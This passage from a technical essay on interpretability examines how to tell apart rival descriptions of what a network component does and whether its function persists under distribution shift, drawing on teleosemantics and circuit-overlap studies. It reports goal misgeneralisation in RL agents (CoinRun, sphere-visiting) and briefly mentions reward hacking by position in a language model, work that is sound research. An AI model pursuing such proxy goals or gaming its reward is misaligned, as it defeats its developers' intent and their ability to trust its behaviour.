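Most of the text in the stories is of the first kind, on which the two descriptions make the same predictions, so more stories of the same sort would hardly help distinguish them. If 950 of 1,000 test inputs are of this kind and the head follows the relational description perfectly, the categorial description still scores 95% overall, but it scores zero on the other 50. The score on those 50 is the one to report. A head might also fit neither description. For example, it might promote "Styles" in the second row and "Potter" in the third, which would suggest a mixture of a learned association and copying.

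For the relational description, the researcher should decide before seeing the results what counts as a match, which earlier occurrence to use if there are several, and what happens if there is none. Otherwise it is too easy to adjust the relation to fit the results.

The same method can separate two relational descriptions. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, asked whether some heads copy whole words or concepts instead of single tokens. A model can copy a list of English words either way, so they also tested lists of nonsense tokens, which have no meaning to copy, and translation from lists of foreign words, where the tokens differ but the meaning stays the same. In Llama-2-7b, ablating the token-copying heads ruined nonsense copying and left translation largely intact. Ablating the concept-copying heads damaged translation and had no effect on nonsense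 copying. The model could still copy English words after either ablation.

Two other models gave similar results, but in a fourth, Pythia-6.9b, the results for the token-copying heads were less clear. The division isn't perfect, since some heads seem to copy the next "thing", whether that is a token or a concept. But ablation on English lists alone would have suggested that neither group mattered for copying.

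Sometimes two descriptions of a function lead to different predictions under only one kind of shift. Oskin hid a fact in a long document among three decoys of the same form, then asked models for it either by its exact key word or by a description, such as "the pet" for a cat. When the fact was a thousand tokens back, the models answered at least nine in ten of the questions that used a description. At 32,000 tokens, Mistral-7B still answered about nine in ten questions that used the exact word but almost none that used a description. These results concern whole models, not single components, but they show how a relation that looks like "find the passage about the same thing" at short range can turn out to be "find the same word" at long range.

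## Finding rival functions that training cannot tell apart

Sometimes two descriptions of a component predict the same behaviour on every training input. Suppose every stamp in the training scans was in the top left corner, and no other dark mark ever appeared there. A component that detects stamps and a component that detects any dark mark in that corner would send the same signal on every training scan. The loss depends only on the network's outputs for those scans, so it would be the same with either component.

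Detecting stamps and detecting corner marks are rival functions because both fit all the training data but differ on other inputs. If a component's function is whatever training kept it for, the training history may not determine which of the two it has. Suppose a new hospital prints the patient's initials in the top left corner, and the component signals "yes" for every scan. Its function may not have changed, since it may have detected corner marks all along. In that case, the new scans only reveal an ambiguity that existed at the end of training.

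### The frog and the magnetic bacteria

Philosophers have argued about this problem since the 1980s, mostly using the example of a frog that snaps at anything small, dark and moving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* sets out Jerry Fodor's version. Suppose that where frogs evolved, the small, dark, moving things were always flies. Then snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things helped frogs equally, so we can describe the frog's detector as being for either. The choice matters when the frog snaps at a pellet someone has flicked past it, which is a mistake if the detector is for flies but not if it is for small, dark, moving things.

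The usual reply, that selection favours a trait because of what the trait causes, explains why a heart's function is to pump blood and not to make a thumping sound, but it doesn't settle the frog's case. The frog got fed by responding to small, dark, moving things, so the prey's look and its food value both helped to cause the detector's success. Neander gives the example of a gene that changes the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin. The change lets the blood take up more oxygen, so the antelope can graze on higher ground, where the pasture is richer. Selection favoured the gene for this whole chain of effects, so asking what it was selected for doesn't single out one effect.

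Fred Dretske's 1986 example is a kind of ocean bacterium that oxygen kills. It contains tiny magnets that line up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes down to the north, so a bacterium that follows its magnets swims down to the oxygen-poor sediment. If someone moves it to the southern hemisphere, its magnets lead it up to the surface, where it dies. A bar magnet held overhead has the same effect. In both cases the magnets have failed if their function is to indicate oxygen-poor water, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

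Dretske concluded that such a simple creature gives no clear case of error. He suggested that a signal stands for a definite distant object only if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect that object, because then no fixed list of nearby cues fits the signal equally well. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so the list is then complete and fits the signal as well as the object does. The same objection applies to a network with frozen weights throughout deployment, because it has already stopped learning.

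### What the user of a signal needs and what its producer responds to

Millikan looks at the consumer, the system that uses the signal. The frog's prey-catching system helped ancestral frogs only when there was food where the tongue landed, so the signal's function is to indicate food. For a network component, the consumers are the later parts that use its output. A "yes" from the cue-reader lowered the loss only when the patient was sick, so on this view the signal's function is to indicate disease. This view therefore gives no reason to choose between stamps and corner marks, because the consumers needed neither.

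Critics say that this makes functions too specific. An infected fly doesn't help a frog, and neither does a healthy one if a crow is nearby, so perhaps the signal should mean "uninfected food with no crow about". Paul Pietroski imagines the kimu, colour-blind creatures in which a mutation produces a pleasant brain state in response to red. They climb a hill every morning to see red things, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the brain state represents the absence of snorf, even though a kimu would walk up to a red flag surrounded by snorf. Millikan accepts this result. The result is easier to accept for a network component, because we can say that a signal's function is to indicate disease without supposing that the component has any concept of disease.

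Neander looks instead at what the mechanism that produces the signal responds to. A frog's visual system isn't sensitive to nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured it for that sensitivity. Its function is to respond to small, dark, moving things. The system also responds to the light that reaches the eye, but Neander excludes the light because the system responds to it as a means of responding to the object. This answer is especially useful for networks, because a researcher can test a component on any input. If the cue-reader signals "yes" for a scan with initials in the corner and no stamp, it responds to corner marks. But on this view, an undamaged component would rarely count as making a mistake, however many patients the network misdiagnosed.

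Others accept the indeterminacy. Dennett sees no problem with it, and David Papineau thinks content is indeterminate in creatures without distinct beliefs and desires. Someone who took this view of a learned component would list the rival functions that its training history doesn't rule out, and would not choose among them.

Millikan's and Neander's answers are both worth knowing, so an engineer doesn't have to decide which philosopher is right. The system is at risk wherever the two answers differ.

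| Case | What the producer responds to | What the consumer needs | Where they come apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | Something small, dark and moving | Food | A pellet |
| Bacterium | The local magnetic field | Oxygen-poor water | The other hemisphere |
| Cue-reader | A stamp, or any dark mark in the corner | Disease | A hospital with other habits |

### The coin and the coloured spheres

In machine learning, the best-known examples come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in an environment and training strengthens behaviour that leads to reward. Goal misgeneralisation happens when the agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than what training rewarded. Some researchers dislike the term because it suggests that there was one natural way to generalise from the training data and the agent missed it.

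*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

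The agent sometimes collected the coin, but apparently by accident. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that the agent scored almost the same when the coin was invisible.

"Go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward throughout training. The weights were the same in both tests, so the agent didn't switch goals when the coin moved. Moving the coin showed which of the two goals its behaviour fitted.

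A third rival appeared in the agent's critic, which estimates how much reward will follow, rather than in its actor, which chooses moves. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. In all 114 runs where the agent reached the wall, the actor took it straight through, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor and critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, despite being trained together on the same levels. A correct label for what the whole agent pursues may thus be wrong for one of its parts.

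Shah and colleagues' main example is an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world, in an order chosen at random for each episode. The agent gains reward for each correct visit and loses reward for each wrong one. In training, it was often accompanied by a scripted bot that visited the spheres in the correct order and could vanish partway through. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after the bot had gone.

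The researchers then replaced the bot with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and scored far worse than an agent that moved at random. The agent's input included its past rewards, which indicated that the order was wrong. But in training, following the bot had meant visiting the spheres in the correct order.

When Shah and colleagues instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. A test like this doesn't help distinguish the rival functions, because the agent's behavior no longer fits either one.

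These agents were small and are now several years old, but the same kind of ambiguity arises in language models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, a 2026 paper, describes training a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was A. The model learned to choose answers by their position.

### Whether behaviour shows what a component is for

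All of these experiments observe whole systems. Shah and colleagues say that their definition of a goal doesn't require the model to represent one internally. An agent that runs right might contain a component that detects coins correctly but has no influence on its moves, and we couldn't tell this from its behaviour.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to label strings of parentheses as true or false, and looked inside the models. Each true training string had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and was properly nested, like "(())". The false strings had neither property. A model could therefore label the training strings correctly by counting or by checking the nesting. The test strings, such as "())(", had equal numbers but were badly nested.

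All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training, but on the test strings some followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. A smaller group labelled a string true whenever it began with an opening parenthesis. This rule is wrong for half of the false training strings, so these models cannot have been relying on it for strings like those. Li and colleagues suspect that it came from a circuit that helped early in training, which the models later learned to suppress, but only on familiar inputs. If so, a list of rivals limited to rules that fit all the training data would omit the rule that these models follow in deployment.

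The attention heads were even harder to interpret, because heads that predicted rule-following did not always contribute to it. Some heads distributed their attention according to where the nesting went wrong, and models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on the test strings. To test whether these heads carried out the rule, Li and colleagues forced all heads to spread their attention evenly. Models with one type of nesting-sensitive head then followed the rule less well, as expected, but models with another type followed it better, so those heads had been hindering rule-following.

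The same intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and test strings were weakly correlated (0.24). Ablating the heads on training inputs would therefore have revealed little about what they did on other inputs. The models were tiny and the task artificial, but this makes the result more worrying because larger models are harder to analyse.

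### How many separating examples are enough

Adding training examples that separate the rivals is the obvious remedy. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a smaller share may not be enough. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels on which pursuing the substitute goal costs reward, and scale rewards so that each level is worth between 0 and 1. An agent that always pursues the substitute loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each of these, so

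$$\text{average shortfall} \le \alpha$$

Real training stops short of the best possible average score, say within $\varepsilon$ of it. If the fraction $\alpha$ of levels that separate the goals is at most $\varepsilon$, an agent with entirely the wrong goal can also score within $\varepsilon$ of the best average. For example, if training stops within 0.02 of the best average and 1% of levels separate the goals, the wrong goal lowers the average by at most 0.01. The average score therefore doesn't rule out such an agent, though this doesn't show that training will produce one.

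Another test used a simulated mouse in a maze. In one task, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, and ordinary training produced a cheese-seeking mouse only when the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of levels. In another task, the cheese usually sat on a dish, and it was enough for the cheese to be off the dish in 1% of levels. The share of such levels needed evidently depends on the task, so the 2% found in CoinRun isn't a general rule.

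Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training on the levels where the agent's *regret* was highest. Regret is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score on a level. A mouse that heads for the corner has high regret wherever the cheese is somewhere else, so the method shows it more of those levels. In the corner task, every version of the method worked when 1% of the available levels had the cheese outside the corner. The most flexible version, when given exact regret values, worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share they tried, down to one level in 100,000. With estimated values, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complicated task.

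The method needs some separating levels, or a way to create them, and a correct reward on each. With these, the ambiguity in the training history also largely disappears, because only a component that helps the mouse find the cheese keeps improving the mouse's score on those levels.

### Can a preference for simplicity settle it?

If training always found the simplest function that fits the data, we could predict which rival function a component had learned without needing inputs that separate the rivals. This idea has some support. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals that are easier to learn than the intended one, because they use simpler features or because the agent encounters them more often. In one experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem, which matched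 the original goal in colour but not shape, 89% of the time.

A small calculation shows what such a preference can depend on. Let $x$ be $+1$ for a sick patient and $-1$ for a healthy one, and suppose that two properties of the scan both match $x$ throughout training. One shows up more strongly, so the network receives them as $3x$ and $x$. Its output is $3w_1x + w_2x$, and training adjusts the weights until

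$$3w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this. Each training step changes $w_1$ three times as much as $w_2$, so if both start at zero, they end at 0.3 and 0.1. On a later scan where the strong property indicates disease and the weak one doesn't, the output is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, so it follows the strong property.

But if the weights start at $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 1$, the output is already correct on every training scan, so training changes nothing and the network relies entirely on the weak property. Weight decay, a common addition to training that pulls every weight towards zero, would gradually remove this effect of the starting point. The preference also depends on how the images are processed. It would reverse if the weak property reached the network as $5x$.

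Li and colleagues found a similar dependence in their models. One-layer models never learned the nesting rule. Weight decay pushed two-layer models towards nesting, but one-layer and three-layer models towards counting. The random starting weights also affected which rule a model learned. So which rule is simplest depends on the architecture and training settings, and even when those are known, it may take an experiment to find out.

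The calculation also shows that a network can combine rival functions. Starting from zero, it uses both properties, in a ratio of nine to one. Shah and colleagues found a similar mixture in a game where agents collect apples for reward and pick up shields against monsters. An agent trained only on short episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, collected too many shields after the monsters had gone, but it also collected apples.

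Simplicity therefore helps us guess what a component responds to, but it has no bearing on what the later parts of the network, or the people using it, need the signal to indicate. A corner mark may be much easier to detect than a disease, but that doesn't make detecting corner marks the network's function.

### A procedure for finding the rivals

The first step is to list the properties that occur together in the training data whenever the component is active. The list should include task-related properties as well as positions, image artefacts and the habits of whoever collected the data. Given what Li and colleagues found, it should also include rules that fit only most of the data.

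The next step is to search the training data for inputs on which the rival functions disagree. In the original cue-reader example, the stamp and the diagnosis disagreed in 5% of training scans, so a stamp detector and a disease detector would give opposite signals on 500 scans out of 10,000. The component follows the stamp on all 500. A researcher who checked those scans separately, instead of relying on the overall accuracy of 95%, could have identified it as a stamp detector before the network reached the new hospital.

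For rivals that never separate in the data, build inputs that separate them and change as little else as possible. CoinRun needs two tests for its three rivals:

| Test | If the goal is the coin | If the goal is the wall | If the goal is to go right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin in the middle, solid wall | Goes to the coin | Goes to the wall | Goes to the wall |
| No coin, permeable wall | No clear prediction | Stays at the wall | Goes through the wall |

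To test an internal component, researchers can record its activity and the network's answer on these inputs, then intervene on the component to see whether the answer depends on it. They would need to repeat the tests on networks trained from different random starts before claiming that this kind of training generally favours one rival function.

If no training input separated the two properties, the tests can still show which one the component responds to, but not that training kept it for that property rather than the other. An accurate report would be: "This component responds to dark marks in the top left corner. Training kept it because, in the training scans, those marks were stamps and usually went with disease." If the component then responds to a patient's initials in that corner, it would be wrong to report that its function changed in deployment.

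Some rival functions agree on every possible input, so no deployment could tell them apart. For example, a figure with straight sides has three sides exactly when it has three angles, so it makes no practical difference whether a triangle detector is for detecting three sides or three angles.

The rival functions that are hardest to tell apart give different outputs only on deployment inputs that nobody can label. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent trained on questions whose labels are always correct. The agent might learn to give the correct answer or the answer that a human engineer would give. These answers are the same for every question that humans can evaluate, and training can't include questions that are too hard for humans. A researcher can ask the agent such a question, but without knowing the correct answer, they can't tell from the reply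 which function the agent has learned.

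## Testing whether the function persists on shifted inputs

After a researcher has described a component's function from training inputs and ruled out the rival descriptions that the data can rule out, the next step is to test the component on inputs like those it will receive in deployment. The test requires a criterion for when the function counts as the same, because the same results can pass one criterion and fail another.

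### What has to stay the same

A researcher could compare the component's behaviour, the effect of removing it, its partners (the parts that supply its input and the parts that respond to its output), or the success of the whole network. For the cue-reader, these comparisons disagree:

| What to compare | Training hospitals | New hospital | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour on a stamped scan | Signals "yes" | Signals "yes" | Yes |
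| Effect of removal on accuracy | Falls by 45 points | Rises by 40 points | No |
| Partners | The rest of the network follows the signal | The rest of the network follows the signal | Yes |
| Success of the whole network | 95% | 10% | No |

When a component's weights are frozen, its input-output map can't change, so testing its behaviour on shifted inputs tests whether the description of its function still fits. For example, "signals 'yes' for stamped scans" fits at every hospital, while "signals 'yes' for sick patients" mostly fits at the training hospitals but mostly fails at the new one.

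The right comparison depends on what "function" means. For a causal role, the most important things to compare are the effect of removing the component and the other components it interacts with. For a deployment function, the network's success also matters, but success alone is weak evidence because other components may be responsible. None of the four comparisons tests the selected-effect function, which was fixed during training.

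In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) addresses the related question of when a finding about one model carries over to another. Trott lists five ways components of two models could correspond. They could meet the same functional definition, sit at a similar depth, emerge at a similar point in training, interact with other components in similar ways, or occupy similar regions of weight space or activation space.

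Only part of this list is useful for a single frozen network. A head's depth, training history and weights are the same for every input, so they always agree. The functional definition and the interactions can change with the input, and they roughly correspond to the comparisons in the table. In activation space, one can also check whether the component's activity on new inputs stays in the region it occupied in training. Trott mentions prompts only in a footnote, as another way cases can differ, and sets no threshold for how similar they must be.

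Trott's own experiment shows how the criteria can give different results. Trott tracked heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in nine training runs of each of four small Pythia models. These heads consistently appeared at around 1,000 training steps, but their positions varied much more between runs. Trott adds that this attention pattern is necessary but not sufficient for calling something a previous-token head, since it doesn't show what the head contributes.

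### Keeping the component and repeating the intervention

The most direct test keeps the component fixed and repeats the same intervention on new inputs. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, did this with attention heads in Pythia-410M. Each prompt contained 200 letters, some of them B and the rest C, followed by 50 As and a request to choose between "various" and "successful". Neither answer is correct, but raising the number of Bs from 50 to 150 shifts the model's preference between the two words. The researchers looked for small sets of heads that carry this shift, and scored each set by

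$$\text{share removed} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{ablated}}|}{|\Delta|}$$

where $\Delta$ is the shift in the intact model and $\Delta_{\text{ablated}}$ is the shift with the heads' outputs set to zero. If the shift is normally 2 logits and falls to 0.5, the heads account for 75% of it.

They ran a separate search for each of four orderings of the letters, such as all the Bs first or the two letters alternating. The searches found sets of 1 to 12 heads, and ablating these sets removed 65.5% to 91.6% of the shift. They also replaced the heads' outputs with their average outputs at the opposite count, and scored how closely this reproduced the full shift. A score of 1 is perfect, and a negative score means the swap left the model further from the target than no swap.

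Then they changed the prompts and kept the heads the same:

| What changed | Result with the same heads |
|---|---|
| The numbers of Bs and Cs | Ablation removed 61% to 84% of the shift |
| The wording of the request | Ablation removed 64% to 93% |
| The answer words | Ablation removed 77% for "yes" and "no", 38% for "cat" and "dog" |
| The order of the letters | Swap scores ranged from −0.84 to +0.89 |

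The heads kept their effect when the counts changed, but when the order changed, the results ranged from close agreement to worse than useless. In a scan of 1,024 combinations of answer words and orderings, the heads met strict thresholds for both ablation and swapping in only 6% of cases. They may still have had some effect in the other cases, but the claim that "these heads carry the effect of the count" is too broad unless it lists the conditions under which it holds.

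The same paper also tests a much bigger shift. The model read sixteen short reports about something with two possible states, such as "the item is open" and "the item is not closed", and answered whether more of them supported one state than the other. The researchers balanced the wording so that counting the word "open" wouldn't help. The intact model was right about 77% of the time. The researchers had found eight heads using only letter prompts with "yes" and "no" as answers. Ablating these heads lowered accuracy on the reports by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. Ablating eight heads chosen using the reports themselves lowered it by 15.2 points.

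This is good evidence that removing the heads still has an effect when the inputs change from letters to sentences, though the effect is about half as large. It is weaker evidence about what the heads do. Li, Khargonekar and Shen point out that the heads might weigh evidence in both tasks, or might just help to write "yes" or "no" in both. The shift from letters to sentences doesn't separate these rival functions, in the sense of the previous section, because the answer words stayed the same. A better test would keep the reports and ask for the answer in different words. The drop to 38% for "cat" and "dog", in heads chosen with "various" and "successful", is some reason to suspect that the answer words matter.

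### The indirect-object circuit on altered prompts

Researchers can test a whole circuit in the same way. The circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small supposedly carries out three steps: find the names, discard any name that appears twice, and output the remaining name. For the prompt "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", these steps produce "Anna".

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote prompts on which those steps should fail. In "After Anna and Tom sat down, Anna smiled. Tom passed the salt to", both names appear twice, so discarding repeated names leaves nothing. Other prompts contained the right name three times. The researchers compared the intact model with the circuit alone, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average activity. The numbers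 show how strongly each favoured the right name, in logits:

| Prompt | Whole model | Original circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Right name once | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Right name twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Right name three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

On the altered prompts, the circuit does much better than the model, which is a problem because a circuit is supposed to explain what the model does. The difference comes from how the test was done. In the original prompts, only "Tom" appears twice, so the circuit includes a route to the heads that detect repetition only from the second "Tom". In the altered prompts, "Anna" also appears twice. The second "Anna" reaches those heads in the intact model, but the test has cut that route. The heads therefore receive only the repeated "Tom", which later heads suppress, and the circuit gives the right answer for a reason that doesn't apply to the model.

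Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on the altered prompts. They found all 26 original parts and all 110 original connections, plus 10 more connections for each extra "Anna". With the extra connections, the circuit's preference for the right name fell to 1.62 logits for two Annas and 0.97 for three, closer to the model's own preference. Each part seems to keep its role, but the repetition detectors now also detect the repeated "Anna", which makes later heads suppress the right answer.

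The altered prompts also showed that GPT-2 Small does better when the right name comes first, which the three steps leave out. One early head attends mostly to whichever name appeared first. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) studies a larger GPT-2 and describes part of the circuit as a general procedure for copying from a list of options. That procedure would apply to many things besides indirect objects, which suggests that the original label was also too narrow.

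### Finding the circuit again and measuring overlap

Instead of keeping the circuit fixed, a researcher can search for it from scratch on shifted data and check whether the same parts turn up. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), also called Jaccard overlap:

$$\text{IoU}(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose the circuit found on training data has 20 parts, the circuit found on shifted data has 25, and the two share 15. Together they contain $20 + 25 - 15 = 30$ different parts, so the IoU is $15/30 = 0.5$.

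Whether an IoU of 0.5 is high depends on how large the circuits are relative to the network. If two circuits each contain a random third of the network's parts, they share about a ninth of the parts and together cover about five ninths, which gives an IoU of about 0.2. If each contains a random 70%, the IoU is about 0.54, and if each contains a random 1%, it is about 0.005.

A practical problem is that a search can give a different circuit when someone swaps a few examples, even without any real shift. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to remove the parts that cause this. In their main experiments with images, they start from 50 pictures of one class, such as crocodiles. They delete each picture with a probability of 60%, find a circuit from the ones that remain, and repeat this 1,000 times. A part stays in the certified circuit only if they can be confident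 that more than 95% of such runs would include it. They prove that the decision about such a part stays the same under any $r$ additions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

Here $p$ is the deletion probability and $\tau$ is the required share of runs. With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the fraction is about 1.17, so $r = 1$. The guarantee for images therefore covers a change to one picture out of 50. For language tasks, with more aggressive deletion, it covers up to 59 changes. The image guarantee doesn't cover switching to a different kind of picture, so any claim about distribution shift needs experimental evidence.

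Certified circuits found on ordinary photographs were tested on a shifted set, ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs that image classifiers often get wrong. The whole network was right on 7% of them, ordinary circuits on up to 60%, and certified circuits on up to 94%. But Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every picture would have scored 100%. The test can't distinguish a circuit that recognises crocodiles in difficult photographs from one that has lost the ability to answer anything else, but adding pictures of other animals would make this possible.

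They also searched for each circuit again on four shifted collections and measured the overlap with the original. Certified circuits generally had a higher median IoU than ordinary ones, and it varied less between classes. Some of this gain is built in, since the method discards exactly those parts whose inclusion depends on which pictures happen to be in the sample. Still, it didn't have to carry over to photographs with unusual backgrounds, poses and weather, and it did. (That collection covered only six classes.)

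The exception was ImageNet-O, which contains objects that belong to none of the network's classes. For both methods, the overlap on this dataset varied widely from class to class. Anani and colleagues suggest that the circuits for some classes reconfigure when the network processes such anomalies. It is also unclear what function should have persisted, because a crocodile circuit has no obvious function on images of objects outside the network's classes.

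### Why shared parts don't prove a shared function

The cue-reader network uses exactly the same parts at both kinds of hospital, so its IoU is 1, but the cue-reader helps at one kind and hurts at the other.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that one search method found identical circuits in Gemma-2 models for two different tasks, Boolean logic (e.g. evaluating "true and false") and indirect object identification (e.g. working out who received the salt). The circuits consisted of large components that can each do many things, so the same component may serve a different function in each task. Circuits made of single neurons barely overlapped between tasks, with an IoU of at most 0.19 except for two closely related question sets.

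Parts can also stay the same while the connections between them change. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares circuits for different tasks and consistently finds more overlap in parts than in connections. A component that keeps the same neighbours but has different working connections counts here as having different partners. A report of high overlap should therefore state the size of the units and whether it counts parts or connections.

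Overlap can still be useful evidence. de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 13 language models the same sums in digits and in words. They identified the 1% of neurons that mattered most for each format:

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Digits ("44 + 22") | 87.4% | – |
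| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

Two random sets of 1% each would have an IoU of about 0.005, so even the Italian overlap is about 14 times chance. Models with more overlap were more accurate in English and Spanish, though the trend in Italian was not statistically significant.

The results for single sums are more informative about function. When a model hardly used its digit circuit on a sum in words, it almost always got the sum wrong. When it did use the circuit, it was more likely to be right but still often failed. So low use of the circuit predicted failure much better than higher use predicted success. De Varda and colleagues say they have no theory of why this works or when it would stop working, and that knowing which neurons are active doesn't show which computation those neurons carry out.

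In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 16 digits alongside related tasks with up to 32 digits. In some runs, the models could then add numbers longer than any in their addition training. The models that could do this tended to be the ones that used the same attention heads for addition and the related task. Other runs, which differed only in their random starting weights, did less well.

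### Why low overlap doesn't disprove it

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin et al., 2026) searched GPT-2 for a set of connections that could identify indirect objects with every other connection set to zero. It then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. Both sets got every prompt right. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, but they shared only 96 of the 2,351 distinct connections in the two sets combined, an IoU of 4.1%.

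Both searches used the same model and task, so the low overlap can't mean that any function changed. If the first search had used training data and the second had used shifted data, the same overlap would have looked like strong evidence of reorganisation.

Whether the model normally uses both sets is less clear. Deleting the first set cut accuracy to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give, even though it left in place 1,193 of the second set's 1,289 connections and every connection in neither set. If the second set were an independent backup, accuracy should have stayed high. The 96 shared connections may be essential, or the connections outside both sets may interfere. With so many connections to choose from, the search might also have found a combination that *can* do the task but that the model doesn't normally use. In any of these cases, low overlap would still be a poor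 test of whether a function has changed.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied an actual shift in inputs. They had models copy a token from earlier in a random sequence, and varied only how common the tokens had been in the models' training text. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. Circuits for rare tokens were larger than circuits for common ones, and the connections differed between frequency bands. If we judged only by how much the circuits overlap, the models would seem to have separate mechanisms for copying rare and common tokens.

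But the circuits worked almost equally well on each other's tokens. In the four larger models, a core shared by most bands was enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within a single band also found different circuits, so some of the difference between bands was noise in the search. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the result "phantom specialization".

A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected a difference. To check their tests, the researchers trained small transformers on a task where one cue meant "copy from the prompt" and another meant "ignore the prompt and use a memorised pairing". Ablations first confirmed that six of these models used different parts for the two rules. The tests then detected the difference in both structure and function. For the copying task, the tests could have missed an advantage of up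 to one or two percentage points, and they didn't measure specialisation at particular positions in the text or inside a single component.

The result also depends on how the researcher runs the circuit. Some studies keep every outgoing connection from each part of the circuit, while others keep only the connections that the search selected. In these experiments, keeping every outgoing connection raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points, which makes nearly any circuit seem to transfer.

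### Testing transfer directly

A better approach is to run the circuit found on training inputs on the shifted inputs, and compare it with a circuit found on the shifted inputs themselves. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) calls this functional overlap, to distinguish it from structural overlap such as IoU. The measure is

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{F(A, B)}{F(A, A)}$$

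where $F(A, B)$ is how well a circuit found on inputs $B$ reproduces the model's behaviour on inputs $A$. If the training circuit reproduces 60% of the behaviour on shifted inputs and the circuit found there reproduces 80%, transfer is 0.75.

Circuits sometimes fail to transfer between variants of the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for such variants overlap with an average IoU of between 0.30 and 0.66, depending on the task and model. In one task, the model must keep track of which things belong together. On variant 8 of this task, the circuit found on that variant reproduced 93% of the behaviour of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while the circuits from variants 4 and 3 reproduced 63% and 39%. Variant 3's circuit transferred worse than variant 4's even though it overlapped more with variant 8's circuit (0.46 compared with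 0.40).

How well a circuit transfers between two variants also depends on the direction. The circuit from variant 8 reproduced 96% of the behaviour on variant 3, compared with 108% for variant 3's own circuit (a score above 100% means the circuit overshoots the model). IoU is symmetric by definition, so it can't measure this difference. For deployment, the relevant direction is from training inputs to deployment inputs.

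Even when a component performs well on shifted inputs, its score needs to be compared with the whole model's. On prompts that contained the name Anna three times, the indirect-object circuit scored 2.6 times as high as the whole model, a sign that something was wrong.

### Predicting what happens on unseen data

A demanding test of an explanation is to use it to predict what the model will do on new inputs before running the model on them. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) gave an early warning that explanations can fail this test. Researchers often simplify a component to understand it, for example by keeping only the few directions in which its activity varies most. Friedman and colleagues put such simplified versions back into the model to see whether they behaved like the originals.

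The researchers trained models to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the information that the second layer uses to decide where to attend. With this information reduced to as few as four dimensions, the simplified model made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still nearly perfect but the simplified model often made different predictions, so anyone relying on the simplified model would have wrongly expected the original to fail there.

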